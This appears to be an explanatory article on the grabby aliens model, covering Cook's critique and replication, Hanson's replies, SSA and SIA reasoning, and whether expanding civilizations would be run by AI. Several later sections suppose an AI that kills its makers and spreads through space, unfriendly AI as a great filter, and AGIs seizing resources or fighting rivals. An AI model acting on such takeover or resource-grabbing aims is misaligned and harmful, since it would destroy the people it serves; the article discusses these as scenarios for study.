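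Cook points out that Hanson's group implicitly used SSA, with a reference class of observers in civilizations that are not yet grabby. Their argument from earliness has the same form as the Doomsday argument, which applies SSA to people. About 100 billion humans have lived so far, so we are in the first half of all humans if the total will be 200 billion, but in the first 0.1% if it will be 100 trillion. The Doomsday argument concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise expect. Anyone who rejects that conclusion but accepts the argument from earliness needs to explain why the two arguments should be treated differently.

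### Cook's replication

In 2022 Cook rebuilt the model with eight uncertain parameters. Four describe the evolution of life: the number of hard steps, their average difficulty, the length of the delay steps, and the chance of passing the try-once steps. Two describe habitability: the maximum habitable lifetime and how hostile the early universe was. The last two are the share of civilizations that become grabby and how fast they expand.

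He started from three sets of prior probabilities, which differ in how many hard steps they favour. He chose the middle set to resemble the 2018 estimates by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had surveyed the scientific uncertainty about how common civilizations are. Under the middle set, the median is about one civilization ever arising in a volume the size of the observable universe.

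Cook then updated these priors on four observations: when humanity appeared, the 4.5 Gyr that life has had on Earth, the roughly 1 Gyr it has left, and the absence of visible grabby civilizations. The table gives the resulting probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

| Rule and reference class | Prior with fewer hard steps | Middle prior | Prior with more hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
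| SSA, civilizations not yet grabby | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SIA | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

Using the same rule and reference class as Hanson's group, Cook reached the opposite conclusion. His model could also make humanity typical by assuming that no planet stays habitable for very long. Most civilizations would then arise on planets like Earth, and there would not be many later ones for a deadline to prevent.

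If planets of long-lived stars are certainly habitable, that solution is unavailable. Worlds with a deadline are then more probable under SSA, and Cook concludes that grabby civilizations most likely exist in our future. But the reversal is gradual. When he spread his priors evenly over wide ranges and set a lower limit of 30 Gyr on the maximum lifetime, the probability of being alone was still 59%.

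In another test, he used a prior for the maximum lifetime centred on 500 Gyr, with only a 0.3% chance of values below 10 Gyr. The update raised that chance to 55% and put the probability of being alone at about 58%. Under SSA, the fact that we live on a short-lived planet around a short-lived star can overwhelm a strong prior belief in long-lived habitable planets.

### Can many hard steps and long-lived planets go together?

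In an appendix, Cook argues that the original paper may be mistaken in comparing humanity with two different groups of civilizations. Hanson's group estimated the number of hard steps partly from how much habitable time Earth has left, which implicitly compares humanity with civilizations on planets that last about as long as Earth. They then called humanity early compared with all civilizations, including those on much longer-lived planets.

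Cook thinks Hanson et al. should have used one reference class throughout. If the class is civilizations on planets like Earth, three to eight hard steps fit well, but humanity is not particularly early, because star formation is dying down and nearly all such civilizations will arise within about 50 Gyr. If the class is all civilizations, humanity may be very early, but its presence on a short-lived planet is then strong evidence against many hard steps.

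He illustrates this with equal numbers of planets habitable for 5 Gyr and for 100 Gyr. About one civilization in 21 arises on a short-lived planet if there is one hard step, compared with about one in 64 million if there are six. Finding ourselves on a short-lived planet therefore strongly favours one hard step over six.

Hanson replied in July 2022, in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. He accepted the example's arithmetic but said that it repeats the paper's claim that, without a deadline, one must assume either few hard steps or short habitable lifetimes. The example contains no deadline, so it cannot show that a deadline would leave the conflict in place.

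Hanson distinguishes two ways in which Earth's short lifetime counts against a high maximum lifetime for planets. First, a higher maximum adds more planets, which makes Earth a smaller share of the total, but raising the maximum a hundredfold shrinks that share only tenfold. Second, a planet's chance of producing a civilization rises with the nth power of its lifetime, so a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long has 4,000 times the chance if n is 1, and 16 million times if n is 2. Hanson argues that a deadline cancels this larger effect because it prevents civilizations from arising during the extra time on long-lived planets.

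He also objects to Cook's priors. Their medians for n are 0, 1 and 3. Their median for the maximum lifetime is about 10 Gyr, although he puts the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 Gyr. In the test with longer lifetimes, about 60% of the final probability was on scenarios with less than one grabby civilization per observable universe, which is too few to create a deadline.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cook conceded that his prior for n was naive because it ignored what biologists know about the difficulty of particular steps. But he stood by his charge of error and built a simpler model to measure the deadline's effect, which was real but weak. In one case, about 5,200 grabby civilizations existed by 20 Gyr after the Big Bang, enough to set a deadline. Our observations were still about 10,000 times less likely in that case than in a neighbouring one with shorter-lived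 planets and almost no grabby civilizations.

The deadline is a weak explanation for humanity's early appearance, partly because it leaves long-lived planets with some advantage. If planets become habitable 5 Gyr after the Big Bang and the deadline falls at 20 Gyr, a long-lived planet can have 15 Gyr to complete its hard steps, three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, its chance of completing them all is 3⁶ = 729 times Earth's. An earlier deadline would reduce this advantage. The explanation also requires the number of grabby civilizations to fall within a fairly narrow range, since too many would have prevented humanity from appearing and too few would still allow later civilizations to appear.

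Hanson is right that a deadline could explain when humanity appeared, as could short planet lifetimes or few hard steps. He is also right that an example without a deadline can't settle which explanation is correct. But Cook's objection has force too. The gaps in Earth's history can be evidence for several hard steps if we also count how unlikely those steps make it that we would be on a planet like Earth. A deadline reduces that penalty but doesn't remove it. The argument from earliness is therefore only as strong as the independent evidence for both many hard steps and long-lived habitable planets. Researchers disagree about the number of hard steps, and some think it could be zero.

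### Why are we not grabby aliens ourselves?

In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) uses the argument from earliness against its own conclusion. If grabby civilizations fill the universe, most observers should eventually live inside them. It should then be surprising that we don't belong to one, for the same reason that it is surprising that we don't live around a red dwarf (the smallest and longest-lived kind of star).

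Cook cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the resources of the supercluster containing the Milky Way could run 10²⁹ simulated human lives per second. Even a tiny fraction of those lives would outnumber all the people who have ever lived on Earth.

Hanson's group can avoid the problem by leaving members of grabby civilizations out of the reference class. Barta objects that if we can exclude them because we know we are not among them, we can exclude observers around red dwarfs for the same reason, and humanity would then no longer look early. Excluding members of grabby civilizations is less arbitrary if the question is when civilizations at our stage arise. But that question is itself a choice, and Cook notes that other choices make the date of humanity's appearance unremarkable.

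Another possibility is that grabby territory contains few or no observers, because the expansion might consist of robotic probes, or of machines or organisms that are not conscious. Barta finds these options unappealing, since even a very low density of observers could add up to a large majority over so much space. Widening the reference class to include all observers does not help the argument either, since in Cook's replication this made it slightly more likely that we are alone.

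### Reasoning with SIA

Under SIA, grabby civilizations almost certainly exist, because SIA gives more weight to worlds with many civilizations like ours, and if such civilizations are common, at least a few probably expand. This argument does not depend on humanity having appeared early.

The same reasoning favours a large R, and so a low chance that humanity will become grabby. This transition chance, f, equals 1/R. Olson and Ord showed that applying SIA means dividing the prior probability of each value of f by f. If 0.5 and 0.005 start out equally likely, their new weights are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.005 = 200, so the odds are 100 to 1 against 0.5.

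Let γ be the rate at which civilizations like ours arise in empty space. Their number today is proportional to γ times the share of space still empty, e^(−γfv³s), where v is the expansion speed and s is a constant set by cosmic history. Raising γ increases this number until grabby civilizations take up too much room, and a smaller f lets γ rise further before that happens. Olson and Ord assumed that every order of magnitude of γ is equally likely over a very wide range. Adding up the possibilities then gives a total proportional to 1/(fv³), which is why the result is divided by f.

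The result depends on that wide range. It also depends on f and v being large enough for expansion to matter, because otherwise SIA changes neither estimate.

A low f could have a harmless cause, such as most civilizations choosing to stay at home. But Olson and Ord show that if f is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of then expanding, and the two have independent priors, SIA lowers the estimates of both. A sky survey that finds no aliens does not change the result for f. Only the start of humanity's own expansion would reverse it, by multiplying each probability by f again, which would return the odds in the example to even.

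Katja Grace had reached a similar conclusion in 2010, which she called "SIA doomsday". As Olson and Ord summarize her argument, SIA favours a Milky Way full of civilizations at our stage, and since we see no sign of them, something must usually stop such civilizations later. Her argument predicts that few civilizations at our stage go on to expand, whereas the Doomsday argument, which rests on SSA, predicts few future people.

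Simulations could change this result. If grabby civilizations run simulations of civilizations like ours, SIA counts the observers inside them too. If each grabby civilization runs a fixed number, the total number of simulated civilizations is proportional to f, which cancels the division by f. Cook found that in that case SIA no longer implies a low transition chance for original civilizations. But a commenter pointed out to him that we would then almost certainly be inside a short-lived simulation.

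Cook prefers not to choose between SSA and SIA. He weights each possible world by its prior probability, by how many copies of us it contains, and by how much our choices matter there, so the answer depends on one's values. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare should act as if grabby civilizations almost certainly exist, giving only 0.2% of the weight to worlds where we are alone. Someone who cares about average welfare should give those worlds 70% to 94% of the weight, although the prospect of very profitable trade with other civilizations could reverse that.

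## Would expanding civilizations be run by AI, and what would that change?

Hanson and colleagues base their argument for expansion on selection and don't invoke AI. Groups that colonize new territory leave more descendants than groups that stay put. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the cosmic commons*, had already argued that selection would eventually determine how colonists behave at a frontier, including how fast and how far they send their "seeds". This reasoning applies to machines as well as living things, as long as they make copies of themselves and the copies differ.

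The model also allows ten million years for a civilization like ours to turn into a grabby one. Disputes about when advanced AI will arrive are usually about years or decades, so they barely affect the model's statistics. Cook calculates that if humanity expands at half lightspeed, starting 100 years later would reduce the volume it could reach by about 0.0000019%. At that rate of loss, a delay of ten million years would reduce it by about 0.2%.

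### Hanson on artificial descendants

In a separate blog post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects artificial life to start dominating our future within a few centuries, which would make natural selection work much faster. He also expects a strong world government by then to limit economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could escape all these limits, so the government might ban interstellar colonization. But the ban would have to hold indefinitely, because a single group that escaped and became grabby would undo it.

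Hanson and his co-authors grant that it may be better if our descendants do not become grabby, but think we might like to have the option. In "Non-Grabby Legacies", a 2021 post reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson considers what humanity would leave behind if it never became grabby. Grabby aliens would arrive in roughly a billion years, probably without having met other grabby aliens. They would want to know what to expect when they do, and human records left on the Moon or Mars could be some of their best evidence. Hanson suggests that anyone who finds this legacy disappointing should work on how to become grabby.

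Hanson defends handing the future to machines in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, where he calls future AIs "literally our descendants". He argues that culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years, and that people are now passing their culture on to AIs. He compares stopping AI out of fear with forbidding anyone to leave Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those at home.

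That comparison depends on AIs inheriting much of what people care about. An AI that killed everyone and then spread through space in pursuit of some unrelated goal would also count as grabby, because the model defines grabby civilizations only by what they do.

### Why expect machines?

Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, which is one reason to expect civilizations to expand. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different final goals would share intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. Cook expects grabby civilizations to have similar goals, whether or not AI runs them. This reasoning applies to anyone who plans ahead, and AI systems may plan further ahead than people do.

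Machines are also better suited to the journey. A human colony needs life support, heavy shielding and a working society for the whole trip. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* points out that a machine can lie dormant for most of the trip, and that a civilization can send many machines and accept that most will fail.

*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes self-replicating probes that would travel at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 of lightspeed. Cook uses these designs to set his own starting estimate of speed, which has a median of 0.5. To power the launches, Armstrong and Sandberg proposed dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and they estimated this would take about 36 years. Someone who rebuilt their model objected, in the discussion of the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future*,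 that the estimate leaves out refining materials and building infrastructure. Even if the work took a thousand times as long, the delay would make almost no difference to the grabby aliens model.

### Does AI explain the empty sky?

Michael Garrett suggested in 2024 that AI might be the great filter, because it may destroy civilizations before they settle a second planet. But an AI that destroyed its makers could then expand, so extinction alone does not make a civilization quiet. Hanson noted years earlier that the disaster behind an empty sky "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an unfriendly AI (UFAI) that spreads between the stars has passed the filter, even if its makers have not. Cook likewise counts such an AI as a grabby civilization.

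AI could still leave the sky empty if it destroyed its makers and then stayed where it was. It might break down without them, or its goals might require no more than one solar system's resources. But this would have to happen almost every time. Hanson (2010) argues in *Beware future filters* that none of more than 10²⁰ old stars has produced a visible civilization, so the whole filter must be at least that large. If a tenth of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, lies ahead of us, humanity has less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of expansion. For AI to account for that tenth, at least 99 of every 100 civilizations that reach our stage would have to end without either the makers or their machines expanding.

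*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* treats the empty sky as evidence that AI is less dangerous than many people fear. If civilizations like ours were common and often produced hostile AIs, we should see some of those AIs spreading. Commenters on the post replied that we might not, because a wave moving at 99.9% of lightspeed would cross the galaxy only about 100 years behind its own light, so hardly anyone would see it coming. Another commenter answered that if such waves were common, they would have taken most of the available space long ago, and most civilizations that see an empty sky would have arisen much earlier than ours.

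Both commenters are partly right, and the grabby aliens model includes both effects. Fast expanders are harder to see, and the date of our arrival limits how many there can be. In the earlier example, a civilization arises when 40% of the universe is already taken. It has an 83% chance of seeing no expanders if they travel at nine tenths of lightspeed, and a 100% chance if nobody expands. An empty sky therefore favours the view that nobody expands by a factor of only 1.2. If expanders travelled at half lightspeed, the factor would be about 36.

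Even an accurate count of expanding civilizations would not show how often AI destroys its makers. If there is one grabby civilization per million galaxies, AIs that killed their makers could have founded all of them or none, and the sky would look the same. The self-indication assumption doesn't help either, because it lowers the estimated chance that a civilization like ours leads to any expansion, including expansion by an AI that has replaced its makers.

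### Could machines expand quietly?

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev thinks machines would probably expand in ways that are hard to see. His argument starts from a threshold at which AI can run, repair and extend industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity will reach that threshold in 50 to 200 years.

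After that, interstellar probes would take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of lightspeed has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. By launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, a civilization could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 targets within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there could be a million to a billion probes within a few million years.

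Ivliev sees such probes mainly as backups. Sending them is rational if pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy everything in one place, V is the value a civilization places on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups, which is tiny. The Russian writer Sergei Popov had argued in 2026 that rational AI would discourage expansion across the galaxy, because its motives are mostly prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but thinks a rational AI would still want backups.

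A backup doesn't need to be conspicuous. Small probes could hibernate for long periods, transmit rarely, limit their numbers and leave living worlds alone. They would give off far too little heat for surveys of distant galaxies to detect.

Ivliev rejects the grabby model's assumption that expanding civilizations visibly change the space they control. He thinks the model would still limit how densely such civilizations are spread. But this holds only if their probes stop new civilizations from arising. Probes that left living worlds alone would set no deadline for new civilizations to appear, so they could not explain why humanity appeared early, and we could infer little from our arrival date about how many expanding civilizations there are.

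Ivliev also argues that it is implausible for every advanced civilization to refuse to expand, because their values will differ and one exception could seed a large region. The same argument counts against the idea that every expansion is quiet, because one civilization that wanted as much energy as possible could visibly transform a large region.

He argues that an old civilization within reach should have left at least a few probes in or near the Solar System. We have found none, so he concludes that there probably was no such civilization. This explanation doesn't rely on civilizations being quiet. Small artifacts could have escaped notice, though, so he recommends looking for them on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits.

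### What would other expanders change for us?

If others are expanding too, a civilization from Earth would get only part of the space it could otherwise reach in its future light cone, which is everything that a signal sent today could ever reach. Cook illustrates this with two possible worlds. The first makes our observations most likely. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare should act as if they live in the second, because their choices would matter so much there.

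| | Best fit to our observations | Where our choices matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Hard steps | 5, averaging 75 Gyr each | 8, averaging 23 Gyr each |
| Civilizations like ours that become grabby | 2.5% | 90% |
| Grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe | 7,000 | 150 |
| Expansion speed (fraction of lightspeed) | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Earth's share of its future light cone | 0.1% | 31% |
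| Median wait until we could see one | 1.5 Gyr | 20 Gyr |

A share of 0.1% would still include at least 100,000 galaxies. In the second world, rivals would take about half of what a civilization from Earth could have reached on its own. How much this matters depends partly on what the rivals do with the space. If their values are close to ours, less would be lost if humanity never expanded.

Cook uses simple models to show how conflict and trade could change these stakes. In the conflict model, all the civilizations in our future light cone fight for the whole of it. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to its territory, and the losers get nothing. In the second world, Earth would have roughly a 31% chance of winning the 63% or so that it could reach without rivals. That averages about 20%, compared with a guaranteed 31% under peace.

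In the trade model, civilizations value different things, so one can sometimes get more of what it wants by trading with another that produces it. Under one assumption about how much values differ, a civilization could profit from trade with 37% of the territory that others hold, and could get back at least twice the value it spends with 14%. Under a more favourable assumption, the figures are 90% and 82%. Cook chose these assumptions for illustration and has no evidence about alien preferences.

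Preparing for war could use a lot of resources even if no war happens. In "An Alien War Nightmare", a 2022 post also reprinted in *Our Future*, Hanson points out that a young grabby civilization would have to decide how much to fear its neighbours long before it knew anything about them. Tiny seeds can travel at half lightspeed and grow on arrival, but moving large military stockpiles faster than about 2% of lightspeed might take a ruinous amount of resources. A worried civilization might therefore tax its interior heavily and start sending supplies to its future borders very early. Hanson thinks that if both sides did this, they could waste much of what they own, perhaps the vast majority.

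None of this will happen soon. In the first of Cook's worlds, the chance that light from a grabby civilization reaches us within the next century is about one in 20 million. Cook thinks the subject matters now mainly because of AI. He thinks it likely that humanity will hand control of the future to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), on purpose or by accident, and that some of the AGI's features will then be permanent. These could include its values, its commitments and how it makes decisions. People who influence its design could make it less likely to fight other civilizations, which he presumes AGIs will also control.

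One objection is that the effects of anything we do now may fade long before an expanding civilization meets another. Cook accepts that if they all fade before Earth's expansion begins, we have no more reason to plan for futures in which Earth expands than for those in which it doesn't. He relies on AGI to make some of the effects last.

But *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a forum post that generalizes Hanson's 1998 argument, predicts that within any civilization, the agents whose values best suit survival, copying and expansion will eventually prevail. If so, peaceful values built into an early AGI could disappear at the frontier. An AGI could prevent this by copying itself exactly and stopping any variants from competing, but it would have to keep doing so for hundreds of millions of years across many galaxies. Cook's case for working on AGI design is therefore strongest if selection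 within a civilization can be stopped, but Hanson and colleagues expect expansion largely because they think it usually can't.

### Do six hard steps mean that AI is hard to build?

If human intelligence was one of the hard steps, building AI might seem hard too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) examines the opposite argument, that human engineers should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution did. But anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in 10²⁰.

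How much this weakens the argument depends on the rule for reasoning from our own existence. SIA favours worlds where intelligence evolves easily, so the argument largely survives under it, but SSA helps less. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that our existence does not guarantee, such as the considerable intelligence that crows and octopuses evolved separately from us. But these animals share a distant ancestor with us, so they cannot show how hard it was for that ancestor to evolve, and none of them has reached human-level intelligence.

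Dates in Earth's history can help estimate the number of hard steps. Suppose there were six in a 5.4 Gyr window, and one was the appearance of animals about 0.6 Gyr ago. The chance that the next hard step would take 0.6 Gyr or less is about 51%. It is 14% for the next two combined and 2% for the next three. So the timing fits one hard step between early animals and humans much better than three. It also fits there being no hard steps in that period, if the 0.6 Gyr was an ordinary delay.

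We can't tell from the timing whether human intelligence was that one step. We also can't tell how hard the step was, because on successful planets hard steps take about the same time on average regardless of difficulty.

Even a firm answer would be weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to engineer. A hard step is hard for natural selection, which has no foresight and keeps only changes that help an organism reproduce. Engineers can aim directly at intelligence and study brains that already work. But a step that was easy for evolution could still be hard for engineers to repeat, because evolution tested enormous numbers of animals over hundreds of millions of years. The current abilities of AI systems are much better evidence than the fossil record about how hard such systems are to build.
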